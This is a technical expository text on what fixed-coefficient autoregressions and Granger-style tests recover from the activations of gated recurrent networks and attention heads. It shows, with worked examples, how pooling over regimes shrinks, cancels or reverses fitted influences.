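In *NetFormer*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a fixed matrix captures changing connections. They simulated four small systems and trained an attention model without softmax to predict the next state. They compared the model's average attention matrix, and a matrix fit by ordinary least squares, with the average of the true connections. The least-squares matrix was about as accurate as the attention average when the connections were constant, but clearly less accurate when they depended on the system's state. Least squares therefore got even the average connectivity wrong, in addition to missing its changes. NetFormer attends across units instead of lags, so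 this result is evidence about state-dependent coefficients in general and doesn't measure how influence is spread over lags.

### An exact copy that looks like a weak influence

Suppose a head copies one earlier token, with weight 1 on that token and 0 on all others, and $B$ is the identity matrix. The distance $D$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 50, and it is drawn independently at each step and without regard to what the tokens contain. Token vectors at different positions are uncorrelated, and each unit has mean 0 and variance 1.

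For any one unit, the head's output is $y_t = x_{t-D}$. Its covariance with $x_{t-k}$ is 1 when $D = k$ and 0 otherwise, which averages to $1/50$ over the values of $D$. Since activations at different lags are uncorrelated, the least-squares coefficient at each of the fifty lags is 0.02. The fitted values have variance $50 \times 0.02^2 = 0.02$, so all fifty lags together explain 2% of the variance. The other 98% is left in the residual, even though the head copies the activation exactly.

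The link is also hard to detect in a short recording. With $T$ tokens, the standard error of each coefficient is about $\sqrt{0.98/T}$. This is 0.03 for 1,000 tokens, which is larger than the coefficient. With 100,000 tokens the standard error falls to 0.003 and the link is easy to detect, but the log-ratio measure of Granger strength would still be only 0.02. A model with 20 lags would explain only 0.8% of the variance, because it leaves out the longer distances.

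The fifty coefficients add up to 1, the true strength of the copying, but only if the choice of position is unrelated to the activation being copied. If the head attends more to tokens on which the unit is strongly active, so that the copied values have twice the average squared size, each coefficient can double from 0.02 to 0.04. The sum is then 2, though the head still copies with strength 1.

When a head's choice of lag is unrelated to the activations it reads, the coefficient at lag $k$ is the share of tokens on which the head looks back $k$ steps, and the variance explained is the sum of the squared shares. A head that looks one token back 90% of the time would leave at most 19% unexplained. Elhage and colleagues found a small number of heads in one-layer models that mostly choose by relative position, including one that attends to the present or the previous token. A VAR would work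 well for a head that always looks at the previous token, but badly for one that searches for content at any position.

The closest published parallel is the selective copying task that Gu and Dao (2023) use in *Mamba* to motivate their recurrent architecture. A network has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random distances among irrelevant ones. They argue that a static convolution kernel, which like a VAR gives each lag a constant weight, cannot handle the varying distances. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) reports a related test that replaced the input-dependent gates of two recurrent models with constants. Both models failed at selective copying and at recalling items from context, but one still easily beat a convolution on a compression task, so how much fixed coefficients hurt performance depends on the task. The parallel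 is imperfect because those networks had to perform the task themselves, while a VAR only describes a network that can already do it.

Statisticians have encountered this problem outside neural networks. In *Variable-lag Granger Causality and Transfer Entropy for Time Series Analysis*, Amornbunchornvej, Zheleva and Berger-Wolf (2020) consider a follower who copies a leader's path with a changing delay. They align the two series and add the aligned leader to the regression as a predictor. If the follower copies exactly, this predictor can leave no residual, whereas fixed lags leave some. They say that the standard test typically fails when the delay varies, although in the fifty-lag example it would succeed given enough tokens. Their alignment assumes that later points in the follower match later points in the leader. An attention head can violate this assumption by looking 3 tokens back at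 one step and 40 at the next.

### The sign of a head's influence

Softmax weights are never negative, so $\alpha_{t,t-k}B_{mj}$ has the sign of $B_{mj}$ at every lag and every token. Averaging over tokens can therefore make one head's value path, the route through the vectors it moves, look weak, but the path's effects at different tokens can't cancel each other.

Elhage and colleagues isolate this path by running a model twice. They record the attention weights in the first run and hold them at those values in the second. In their simplified, attention-only models, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. This function corresponds to the fixed-gate influence in an LSTM.

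The total influence also counts the change in the weights. Raise unit $j$ slightly at an earlier position $s$, and write $\alpha$ for $\alpha_{t,s}$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial o_{t,m}}{\partial x_{s,j}} = \alpha\, B_{mj} + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(b_s - \bar b)\, g_j .$$

Here $b_s$, the $m$-th entry of $Bx_s$, is the value at position $s$ for target unit $m$, and $\bar b$ is the weighted average of these values over the other positions. The factor $g_j$, the $j$-th entry of $W_K^\top q_t/\sqrt{d}$, is the amount by which unit $j$ raises its own position's score.

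The second term can have either sign. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $B_{mj} = 0.5$ and $g_j = -0.5$, the total is $0.25 - 0.50 = -0.25$ if the value at position $s$ is 4 higher than at the others, and $0.25 + 0.50 = +0.75$ if it is 4 lower. In both cases, increasing the source unit reduces attention to its own position, which lowers the target if the value there is higher than at the others and raises it if the value is lower. The update-gate term in a GRU has the same form.

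This term is largest when attention is evenly split between position $s$ and the rest, and it vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches 0 or 1. In the copying example it is zero, so small changes act only through the value path. A large change could still make the head attend to a different token.

In a deeper network, a source can also change the attention weights indirectly. An earlier head can write into a later head's query, key or value, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the product of weight matrices for each connection. A change to the query can shift the attention weights on all earlier positions at once.

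The sign rule can fail without softmax. In *Design Principles for Sequence Models via Coefficient Dynamics*, Sieber, Zeilinger and colleagues (2025) write many sequence models as weighted sums of past value vectors and list the formula for each weight. In several of these models, including Mamba-2 and DeltaNet, the weight is a dot product with no exponential applied, so it can be negative. A single head of this kind can reverse the sign of a connection from one token to the next.

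### Two opposed heads

With softmax, cancellation along value paths requires at least two heads. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) describes a data-generating process that suits this case, in which the next token is a sum over heads and earlier positions. Each term is the earlier token multiplied by the head's fixed matrix and by a gate equal to 0 or 1.

Take two heads that both read the previous token. For a particular pair of units, $B_{mj}$ is +1 in the first head and −1 in the second. The first head is active on a random half of the tokens and the second on the other half, regardless of the source's activation. The target is therefore $x_{t-1}$ half the time and $-x_{t-1}$ the other half, and the pooled coefficient is

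$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0 .$$

The VAR explains none of the variance, however long the recording, so a Granger test based on it cannot detect the source's influence on the target. Yet a change of 1 in the source always moves the target by 1, either up or down.

If the balance shifts slightly, so that the first head is active 60% of the time, the coefficient is only 0.2 and the VAR explains only 4% of the variance. The coefficient averages to zero only if both heads read from the same lag. If the split is even but the second head reads the token two steps back, the coefficients are +0.5 at lag one and −0.5 at lag two, and together they explain half the variance. If both heads read from the same lag and are active on the same tokens, their effects cancel within each step, so the VAR's zero coefficient is correct.

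Softmax attention weights must sum to one, so a head cannot give every position zero weight. (*On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) credits this observation to Miller.) An "inactive" head has to put its weight where it has little effect, such as on a position where $Bx_s$ is close to zero. A simulation of the two-head case needs to include such a position.

There is little evidence of opposed heads in trained models. Elhage and colleagues mention hints of heads that write back the negative of what they read, perhaps to delete old information, but these mostly attend to the present token, which is lag zero. In one of their one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy with a positive sign. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports that in transformers trained on artificial sequences, the task constrained only the heads' combined contribution, so individual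 heads could oppose each other without harming performance. Neither finding shows two heads alternating at the same lag.

### Which layers to regress on which

In the formula for a head, $x_s$ is the layer's input and $o_t$ is part of its output. *Summarize Before You Speak with ARACH* (2026) expresses the attention output of layer $\ell$ as a weighted sum of values computed from $X^{\ell-1}$, the output of the layer below. According to *Sightline* (2026), attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions, since the normalisation and feed-forward steps treat each position separately.

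Within one forward pass, a unit in layer 5 at token 11 can depend on layer 4 at tokens 1 to 11, but not on layer 5 at token 10. If a researcher overwrites layer 5's output at token 10, layer 5's output at token 11 does not change, but layer 6's output at token 11 may.

A VAR fit to a single layer's activations can still have large coefficients. Suppose a head always looks one token back with $B = 0.8$, and the residual stream adds the result to the present input, so that

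$$y_t = x_t + 0.8\,x_{t-1} ,$$

with $x$ uncorrelated from token to token. Regressing $y_t$ on the layer's input gives the right answer, 1 at lag zero and 0.8 at lag one. Regressing $y_t$ on its own past gives 0.49 with one lag, and 0.64 and −0.31 with two. As the number of lags grows, the coefficients approach 0.8, −0.64, 0.51 and so on with alternating signs. The head reads nothing from two tokens back and has no negative weights. These coefficients are correct as predictions, because $y_{t-1}$ and $y_{t-2}$ together carry information about $x_{t-1}$. They don't describe direct influence. Since the attention weight is constant here, none of the discrepancy is regime averaging.

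To study direct influence, a researcher should regress a layer's attention output at $t$ on the layer's normalised input at $t$, $t-1$, $t-2$ and so on. The regression needs lag zero because a head can attend to its own position. If the target is the whole residual stream after the layer, lag zero also includes the residual stream from before the layer, and the feed-forward step adds its own nonlinearity.

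When the autoregression skips layers, it combines many paths into one coefficient. Lu and Yang count the paths between two positions through a stack of linear attention layers, where each path can stop at intermediate positions. A lag of 10 tokens has 11 paths with two layers and 352,716 with twelve.

*Sightline* notes that hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions. These layers carry a state from one token to the next, much as an LSTM does, so earlier steps influence later ones within the same layer.

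### When the model reads its own output

*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes how, during text generation, each new token joins the context that the model uses to predict the next one. A layer can therefore affect its own later activations. For example, a change in layer 5 at token 10 can change token 11. That token is the network's next input, so it can change layer 5 at token 11 and at every later position.

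The route exists only if the model can choose new tokens after the change. *Sightline* removes it by feeding the model the original tokens when replaying recorded outputs. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes a transformer's internal state as a deterministic function of the tokens so far, so replaying also gives essentially the same activations as the original generation. A VAR fit to activations recorded during generation or replay would therefore have the same coefficients, even though editing layer 5 would affect that layer's later activations only during generation.

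The feedback also passes through the choice of a single token. If the model always picks the most probable token, a small change in an activation usually doesn't change the token, so it has no effect by this route. A slightly larger change can switch the token and alter everything after it. If the model samples, a small change shifts the probabilities, so its influence on later activations is an average over the texts that might follow.

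## What the fixed coefficients converge to

The coefficients of a fixed-coefficient VAR fit to a gated network's activations converge to a weighted average of the regimes' conditional influences. A regime's weight depends on how much of the recording it fills and on how strongly the source units vary during it, so a fixed coefficient often differs from the influence averaged over time. If average activations differ between regimes, the coefficient can be nonzero even when neither unit ever influences the other.

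### The weighted average

Let $g_t$ stand for the gate settings at step $t$, and let the influences depend on them:

$$x_t = A(g_t)\,x_{t-1} + e_t .$$

Assume for now that the noise $e_t$ is uncorrelated with $x_{t-1}$ and that the regression has no intercept. Multiplying both sides by $x_{t-1}^\top$ and taking expectations removes the noise:

$$E[x_t x_{t-1}^\top] = E[A(g_t)\,x_{t-1}x_{t-1}^\top] .$$

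Within one regime $A(g)$ is constant, so it can move outside the average over that regime's steps. What remains inside is the second-moment matrix of the sources,

$$\Gamma(g) = E[x_{t-1}x_{t-1}^\top \mid g_t = g] .$$

Its entries are average products of pairs of activations, one step before the gates take the setting $g$. Least squares multiplies $E[x_t x_{t-1}^\top]$ by the inverse of $E[x_{t-1}x_{t-1}^\top]$, which equals $E[\Gamma(g)]$. As the recording grows, the fit therefore converges to

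$$A^* = E[A(g)\Gamma(g)]\,\big(E[\Gamma(g)]\big)^{-1} .$$

The same formula covers a model with several lags if $x_{t-1}$ becomes one long vector that holds all the lagged activations.

With two regimes that fill shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the recording, this is

$$A^* = (p_1A_1\Gamma_1 + p_2A_2\Gamma_2)(p_1\Gamma_1 + p_2\Gamma_2)^{-1} .$$

For a single source with mean zero and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, it becomes an ordinary weighted average:

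$$a^* = \frac{p_1v_1a_1 + p_2v_2a_2}{p_1v_1 + p_2v_2} .$$

In the news example, unit A influences unit B with strength 0.8 inside quotations, which make up a third of the text, and not at all elsewhere. Even with these strengths held constant, the fitted coefficient depends on A's variance in each regime. If A varies equally in both, the coefficient is $0.8/3 \approx 0.27$. If A's variance is 4 inside quotations and 1 outside, quotations get two thirds of the weight and the coefficient doubles to 0.53. If the variance is 0.25 inside and 1 outside, the coefficient drops to 0.09.

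With one source and no intercept, the pooled coefficient lies between the source's smallest and largest influence. When there are several correlated sources, the averaging weights are matrices, and changes in one source's influence can affect another's coefficient.

The same weighting appears in economics, in regressions that estimate the effect of a treatment. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives Angrist's 1998 formula, which weights each group of similar cases by its size times the variance of the treatment within it. Groups in which almost everyone or almost no one receives the treatment therefore get very little weight. In *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, Hazlett and Shinkre (2024) trace these weights to a misspecified model that assumes a single effect where there are several. They argue that a model that lets the effect differ between groups avoids the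 problem.

### Gates unrelated to the earlier state

If the gate settings at step $t$ are independent of the activations at $t-1$, every regime has the same $\Gamma$, so $\Gamma$ cancels and the pooled matrix is the unweighted time average $E[A(g)]$.

Statisticians have long studied this case as the random-coefficient autoregression, in which the coefficient on the series' previous value varies at random. Proïa and Soltane (2016), in *A test of correlation in the random coefficients of an autoregressive process*, recall the standard result that least squares recovers the average coefficient when the coefficient's random variation is independent from one step to the next.

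The usual standard errors are wrong even here, because the part of the source's influence that the fit misses grows with the source's activation. Suppose a unit's influence on itself varies with mean 0 and variance 0.2, the additive noise has variance 1, and both are Gaussian. Proïa and Soltane's formula then gives the estimated coefficient a sampling variance of about $1.45/T$ for a recording of $T$ steps. A test that assumes fixed coefficients uses $1/T$, so it rejects a true average of zero about 10% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

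LSTM and GRU gates usually violate the independence condition because the network computes them from the previous hidden state. A gate that depends only on the current input can also violate it if earlier activations help predict that input.

### Regimes that last

Suppose a unit's influence on its own next value is 0.9 in one regime and 0.1 in the other. Both regimes fill half the recording and have noise of variance 1. If each lasts long enough for the activation to settle, its variance is $1/(1-a^2)$, or 5.26 in the 0.9 regime and 1.01 in the 0.1 regime. The pooled coefficient is

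$$\frac{5.26 \times 0.9 + 1.01 \times 0.1}{5.26 + 1.01} \approx 0.77 ,$$

compared with a time average of 0.5. The 0.9 regime gets 84% of the weight because strong self-influence makes the activation vary more.

For shorter regimes, what the fixed coefficients converge to depends on how often the network changes regime. The table is for a network that leaves its current regime with the same probability at every step.

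| Average regime length (steps) | Pooled coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| Very long | 0.77 |

When regimes last 2 steps on average, the regime at each step is effectively a coin toss. It is therefore independent of the earlier activation, and the fixed coefficient converges to the time average of the regime coefficients. When regimes last 1.1 steps on average, they nearly alternate, so the 0.9 regime usually acts on an activation that the 0.1 regime has just made small. The 0.9 regime therefore gets less than half the weight in the fixed coefficient.

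Persistent regimes also cause the fitted model to assign influence to the wrong lag. With very long regimes, activations two steps apart have a correlation of 0.68, above the $0.77^2 \approx 0.59$ that a one-lag model implies. A two-lag model matches this higher correlation with coefficients of 0.61 at lag one and 0.21 at lag two, although neither regime has any direct influence at lag two.

The one-lag model overstates the average influence of a disturbance over one step but understates it tenfold over 20 steps. Its coefficient raised to the 20th power is about 0.006, so the model predicts that 0.6% of a disturbance remains after 20 steps. The true figure is about 12% in the 0.9 regime and practically zero in the other, an average of 6%.

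Proïa and Soltane proved that persistence biases the one-lag estimate in a simple model. In their model the coefficient at step $t$ is $\theta + \alpha\eta_{t-1} + \eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is independent noise with variance $\tau$ and $\alpha$ sets how much of the last step's noise carries over. Least squares converges to

$$\frac{\theta}{1-2\alpha\tau}$$

and not to the average $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.3$, $\tau = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is 0.375. With $\alpha = -0.5$, so that high coefficients tend to precede low ones, it is 0.25.

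In a follow-up paper, *Comments on the presence of serial correlation in the random coefficients*, Proïa and Soltane (2020) simulated 10,000 series of 500 steps with direct influence only at lag one, then tested for direct influence at lag two. When the coefficients were correlated over time, the tests rejected the true hypothesis of no such influence much more often than the nominal 5%. Even a test designed for random coefficients did so, because it still assumed that the coefficients were uncorrelated over time.

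Persistent regimes are a problem here because the source values were produced under earlier regimes. In a related setting, Pouzo, Psaradakis and Sola (2025), in *On the Robustness of Mixture Models*, fit a model that wrongly treats persistent regimes as independent from step to step. They prove that the model can still recover each regime's coefficients if the source is exogenous, meaning that its values don't respond to the regimes or to the target's noise. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the case where the source is a unit's own past activation.

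### Regimes with different average activations

Gates also shift the level of activity. When an LSTM's input gate opens, for example, the cell adds more of its candidate, which can raise the unit's average value. Each regime then requires its own intercept, as in $x_t = A(g_t)x_{t-1} + b(g_t) + e_t$, but a VAR has only one.

For one source and one target, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the source's averages in the two regimes and $m_1$ and $m_2$ the target's. With a single intercept, the coefficient is

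$$a^* = \frac{p_1v_1a_1 + p_2v_2a_2 + p_1p_2(\mu_1-\mu_2)(m_1-m_2)}{p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + p_1p_2(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2} .$$

The last term in the numerator, the between-regime term, is positive if both units are more active in the same regime and negative if they are more active in different ones. It does not depend on whether either unit acts on the other.

Two units can have a nonzero fitted coefficient even if neither influences the other in either regime. Suppose both average +1 in one regime and −1 in the other, with variance 1 around those averages, and the regimes fill equal time. The numerator is $0.25 \times 2 \times 2 = 1$ and the denominator is $1 + 1 = 2$, so the coefficient is 0.5. In a long recording, a Granger test would show a clear link. If the target's averages were reversed, the coefficient would be −0.5.

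Where there is a real influence, the between-regime term can push the pooled coefficient outside the range of the conditional influences. Suppose the network spends equal time in two regimes and the model has no intercepts. The influence is 1 in the regime where the source averages 1, and 0.5 in the regime where it averages 3, and the source has a variance of 0.1 within each regime. The target then averages 1 and 1.5. Because the target's average rises by only 0.5 while the source's rises by 2, the pooled coefficient is about 0.30, lower than either influence.

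The regime drives both units, as breathing drove both heart rate and blood pressure. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) describes a similar problem in economics, where series seem related because both contain a trend or a break. The apparent link disappears once the regression accounts for that trend or break.

A researcher who knows the regimes can remove the between-regime term by giving each regime its own intercept. In the one-source case, the coefficient then converges to the variance-weighted average of the influences, so this correction removes the false link but not the weighting by variance. The between-regime term also appears when the influences are the same in every regime, so a nonzero coefficient between unconnected units is not evidence that their connection changes.

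### Gates that change smoothly with the state

Often there are no distinct regimes, because the gates are smooth functions of the activations themselves. In that case a result called Stein's lemma gives the limit, provided that the activations are Gaussian. For one activation $x$ with mean zero and variance $v$, and any smooth function $f$ that doesn't grow too fast,

$$E[x f(x)] = v\,E[f'(x)] .$$

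The Gaussian density $p$ satisfies $x\,p(x) = -v\,p'(x)$, so integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[x f(x)] = v\,\mathbb{E}[f'(x)]$. Dividing both sides by $v$ shows that the least-squares slope, $\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]/v$, equals the average derivative.

*Spectral analysis of the Gram matrix of mixture models* (2015) gives the version for several correlated activations, and *Learning Combinations of Sigmoids Through Gradient Estimation* (2017) gives one that allows any mean. Applied to a network with $x_t = F(x_{t-1}, u_t)$, where $x_{t-1}$ is Gaussian and the input $u_t$ is independent of it, the lemma yields

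$$A^* = E[J_t], \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial x_t}{\partial x_{t-1}} .$$

$J_t$ is the full Jacobian, including the gate terms, so the coefficient is an average of total influences and not of fixed-gate ones.

An LSTM's forget gate shows the difference between a source's influence with the gate frozen and its total influence. Suppose a source $x$ with variance 1 feeds only the target's forget gate, with weight 1 and no bias, and the target's old cell value is always 2. The new cell value is then $2\sigma(x)$ plus terms unrelated to the source. With the gate frozen, the source has no influence on the target. The average total influence is $2E[\sigma'(x)] \approx 0.41$, and the pooled coefficient is also about 0.41.

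The lemma also explains the extra weight on high-variance steps. Let the target be $a(x)\,x$, where the gate value $a(x)$ depends on the source. The weighted-average formula gives $E[a(x)x^2]/v$, which the lemma splits in two:

$$\frac{E[a(x)x^2]}{v} = E[a(x)] + E[x\,a'(x)] .$$

The pooled coefficient is the sum of the average influence with the gate frozen and the average gate term. Suppose the source has variance 1 and the gate opens sharply when the source is above 1 or below −1. The gate is then open on 32% of steps, but the pooled coefficient is 0.80. The extra 0.48 is the gate term, which comes from steps near the threshold, where a small increase in the source's size opens the gate.

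### Why several regimes break the Gaussian condition

Activations from several regimes don't follow one Gaussian distribution, even if they are Gaussian within each regime. The mixture can have heavy tails if the variances differ, or two peaks if the means differ. Some activations can't be Gaussian in any regime, such as LSTM hidden values, which always lie between −1 and 1.

For a single source, the lemma can be repaired by giving each step its own weight:

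$$E[(x-\mu) f(x)] = E[\tau(x) f'(x)] .$$

The function $\tau$ is called the Stein kernel. It equals the variance for a Gaussian, so every step then counts equally, but it depends on $x$ for a mixture of two Gaussians. *Edgeworth Expansion by Stein's Method* (2022) gives the formula for both cases.

If a source spends equal time in two regimes, with mean zero in both and variance 1 in one and 9 in the other, the kernel is 3 at $x = 0$ and about 9 at $x = 4$. The derivative at a strongly active step therefore gets about three times as much weight as the derivative at a quiet one.

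When the regimes have different means, steps in the rarely visited gap between them can count much more than typical steps. For example, if the source clusters around −1 and +1 with standard deviation 0.5, the kernel is about 4.7 at zero and 0.88 at the centre of each cluster, so a step near zero counts more than five times as much as one near a cluster centre. If the target jumps steeply from −1 to +1 as this source crosses zero, the pooled coefficient is 0.81, even though a small change in the source would have no effect at almost any step.

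Like the between-regime term, that coefficient reflects the jump between the clusters. *Statistical Guarantees for Estimating the Centers of a Two-component Gaussian Mixture* (2016) gives a version of Stein's lemma for mixtures that adds a term to the average derivative, in which each component's mean is multiplied by the function's average in that component. In the switch example, the source does influence the target, since a large enough change in the source would flip it, whereas no change in the source would flip the target in the earlier example, where a gate moves both units.

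### The guarantee for independent shocks

A linear fit can have a useful causal meaning even when the data aren't Gaussian. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, study what economists estimate when they regress an outcome on a shock, such as a surprise change in interest rates. The outcome may be any nonlinear function of the shock $X$ and the other factors that affect it, but $X$ must be independent of those factors.

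Let $g(x)$ be the average outcome when the shock equals $x$. They show that the regression slope is

$$\beta = \int \omega(x)\, g'(x)\, dx, \qquad \omega(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf 1\{X \ge x\}, X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} ,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{X \ge x\}$ is 1 if the shock is at least $x$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $\omega$ are never negative and add up to one. They rise to a peak at the shock's mean and then fall, and they depend only on the shock's distribution. For a Gaussian shock they equal its density, which gives Stein's lemma again. A VAR that places the shock first and has enough lags yields the same average.

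If a small increase in the shock raises the average outcome at every starting value, the coefficient $\beta$ is positive, even for systems that jump between regimes. One example is an autoregression in which the shock also helps choose the next regime. The shock's total effect there includes its direct effect and the consequences of the regime change, much as total influence in an LSTM includes the gate terms. However, the derivative $g'(x)$ averages over all other conditions, so a positive $\beta$ doesn't mean that the influence is positive in each regime.

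Activations don't meet the independence condition because they are correlated over time, with each other, and with the inputs. A unit's value at $t-1$ also carries information about the gates at $t$ and about the other variables that affect the target. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller make the same point about interest rates, as opposed to surprise changes in them.

Using other units in the regression as controls restores the guarantee only under two further conditions. Given the controls, the source must be independent of the target's remaining causes. The source's mean given the controls must also be a linear function of them, or some of the weights can be negative. Saturating functions such as $\tanh$ make that linearity doubtful in a neural network.

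For instance, suppose a control unit takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the source has means of 0, 3 and 3 at those values, with variance 1 around each mean. The source's influence on the target depends only on the control, whose own effect on the target is linear. By Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's formula, the influences at the three control values get weights of 0.22, 0.89 and −0.11. Because the third weight is negative, a positive influence when the control is 2 would lower the coefficient. If the regression had a separate intercept for each control value, all three weights would be one third.

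Negative weights may do no harm if the influences follow a known pattern. Kitagawa, Wang and Xu (2025) show in *Nonlinearity in Dynamic Causal Effects*, their comment on the paper, that negative weights can disappear from the average if the same effects also occur where the weights are positive and large enough to offset them. A constant influence is the simplest case. A researcher would need evidence of such a pattern for gated units, because the influence is likely to change between states that get different weights. Kitagawa, Wang and Xu also point out that the theory assumes effects that don't drift over time, and that little is known about drifting effects when the shock is continuous.

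Economists usually have to find independent shocks, but a neural network researcher can create them by adding independent random noise to a unit while the network runs. Regressing the target on that noise would give a non-negatively weighted average of the unit's total influence. A VAR fit to ordinary recorded activations would not be guaranteed to give such an average.

### A trained network with known regimes

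In most trained networks the regimes themselves are uncertain. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a recurrent network in which they are known exactly. The current input character $u_t$ selects a matrix and a constant vector, and the update has no other nonlinearity:

$$h_t = W_{u_t} h_{t-1} + b_{u_t} .$$

The analysed version has 216 hidden units and 27 matrices, one for each letter and one for the space. The conditional influence of unit $j$ on unit $m$, given the character, is entry $(m,j)$ of that character's matrix. This holds for changes of any size. There are no gate terms because the hidden state doesn't affect the choice of matrix.

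The network predicted the next character of Wikipedia text about as well as an LSTM or GRU with the same number of parameters, at 1.58 bits per character against 1.59 (lower is better). It did worse than LSTMs on a larger collection of text and when each input was a pair of characters, so it isn't a general substitute for gated networks.

Foerster and colleagues also trained a linear network without switching. It reached 3.1 bits per character whatever its size, barely better than the 3.3 of a naive Bayes model. With a nonlinear readout, it improved to 2.15. This is good evidence that the task needs influences that change. The comparison doesn't measure the bias of a pooled fit, because they trained a new network instead of fitting a VAR to the switching network's activations.

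The formula for $A^*$ gives the pooled matrix if each character is treated as a regime and its frequency in the text as that regime's share of time. To include the constants and the VAR's intercept, a researcher can append a fixed 1 to the hidden state, so that $b_u$ becomes an extra column of $W_u$. Foerster and colleagues also append a 1, but for another purpose.

The fixed coefficients would probably differ from the frequency-weighted average of the 27 matrices. The input alone selects the matrix, but the earlier hidden state is far from independent of the input because the network was trained to predict the next character. Its prediction loss is 1.58 bits per character, compared with 4.75 for guessing among 27 equally likely characters. For example, "u" almost always follows "q", so nearly all the hidden states just after a "q" contribute to $\Gamma$ for "u". The same reasoning applies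 to any language model whose gates respond to the current token, since its earlier state helps predict that token and therefore the regime.

The constants $b_u$ also differ. Their lengths are closely related to how common each character is, and the vectors for vowels resemble one another, as do those for consonants. Average activations are therefore likely to shift with the character. If they do, the coefficients of a VAR with one intercept would include between-regime terms, which a researcher could measure by fitting the VAR first with one intercept and then with 27.

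According to Foerster and colleagues' comparison, the network's hidden states spread their variance more evenly over the available directions than a GRU's do, which makes the network easier to fit with a VAR in this respect. Activations concentrated in a few directions are harder to separate in a regression because $E[\Gamma(g)]$ is then close to singular, and small errors in the estimated covariances can greatly change the coefficients.

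## How the average shrinks, cancels or changes sign

A pooled coefficient can be a small fraction of the influence it averages. It can be zero while one unit acts strongly on another at every step, and it can be negative in a network where no influence is negative. Two regimes are enough for each of these to happen. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use one lag, Gaussian source activations with mean 0 and variance 1 that are independent from step to step, and target noise of variance 1.

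### Shrinkage

Suppose a source influences its target with strength 0.8 on 10% of steps, while a gate is open, and not at all on the rest. If the source varies equally in both regimes, the pooled coefficient is

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.08 .$$

The influence is not 0.08 at any step. A constant influence of 0.08 would give the same coefficient, and so would an influence of 0.16 on half the steps. A weak connection with a constant influence of 0.1 would rank above this one on a map that orders connections by coefficient.

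The explained variance shrinks even more. While the gate is open, the source accounts for 39% of the target's variance (0.64 out of 1.64). Over the whole recording, it accounts for 6%, but the fixed-coefficient fit explains only 0.6%. In general, if a gate is open for a fraction $p$ of steps and blocks the signal completely the rest of the time, the fit explains a fraction $p$ of the variance the source contributes.

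Shrinkage also occurs outside neural networks. Saggioro, de Wiljes and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series*, give the example of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It affects rainfall in India in summer, but climate scientists generally assume its effect is marginal in winter. A regression on the whole year would average the two effects and understate the summer one.

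### Cancellation

If a source's influence on its target is +0.8 on half the steps and −0.8 on the other half, and the source varies equally in both halves, the pooled coefficient is zero. The source still accounts for 39% of the target's variance at every step.

A single LSTM connection can produce this pattern. In the earlier forget-gate example without a candidate weight, the influences of −0.75 and +0.75 average to zero if the cell spends equal time at the two old values and the source's activation is unrelated to which value the cell holds.

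The pooled coefficient is zero when the weighted influences of the two regimes cancel. A regime's weight depends on the source's variance in that regime as well as its share of time steps. Suppose the influence is +0.8 on 80% of steps and −0.8 on the other 20%, and the source's variance is four times as large in the second regime. Both regimes then get the same weight, because $0.8 \times 1 = 0.2 \times 4$, so the pooled coefficient is zero even though the influence averages +0.48 over time.

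Saggioro and colleagues simulated an example of cancellation with two series, $X^1$ and $X^2$. Each series influences its own next value with strength 0.2. $X^1$ also influences $X^2$ one step later, with strength +0.8 in one regime and −0.8 in the other. The regimes alternate, and each covers half of the time steps. PCMCI looks for causal links by testing whether two variables at a given lag remain correlated after accounting for other relevant past values. Its linear version found no link between $X^1$ and $X^2$ when run on the data from both regimes together.

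The fit did find each series' influence on itself, estimating 0.19 for $X^1$ and 0.28 for $X^2$. The true value is 0.2 for both, so the second estimate is clearly too high. The formula for $A^*$ gives 0.20 and 0.28, so this error also comes from pooling. Each value of $X^2$ contains ±0.8 times an earlier value of $X^1$, with the same sign throughout a regime. Because successive values of $X^1$ are correlated, the product of these contributions to successive values of $X^2$ is positive on average in both regimes and doesn't cancel. The fit therefore attributes part of $X^1$'s influence to the past of $X^2$. In a network, a unit that receives a strong input with alternating sign could appear to have a longer memory than it does.

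In another of Saggioro and colleagues' simulated systems, the link changes direction instead of sign. $X^1$ drives $X^2$ in one regime and $X^2$ drives $X^1$ in the other, both with strength 0.8. For long regimes of equal length, the formula for $A^*$ gives a coefficient of about 0.29 in each direction. The fitted model therefore has two units influencing each other, although the influence runs only one way at any given step. The coefficients are below the time average of 0.4 because each series varies less while it is the driver than while it is being driven.

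### Reversal by unequal variance

Suppose the influence is +0.8 on 70% of steps and −0.8 on 30%, and that the source's variance is 1 in the first regime and 4 in the second. The pooled coefficient is

$$a^* = \frac{0.7 \times 1 \times 0.8 - 0.3 \times 4 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 4} = \frac{-0.40}{1.90} \approx -0.21 ,$$

whereas the influence averaged over time is +0.32. The coefficient is negative whenever the variance in the second regime is more than $7/3$ times that in the first, which corresponds to a standard deviation about 1.5 times as large.

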